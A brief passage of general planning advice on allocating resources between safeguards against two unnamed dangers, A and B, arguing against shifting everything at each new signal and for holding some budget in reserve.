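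Planners shouldn't shift all their resources at each new signal, because tests can give false alarms and teams lose time when they change projects. If A's safeguard is two months from completion, it usually makes sense to finish it and use new money for B. A foundation that commits its whole budget for three years would have no money for B, so foundations should hold some back for whichever danger comes next.
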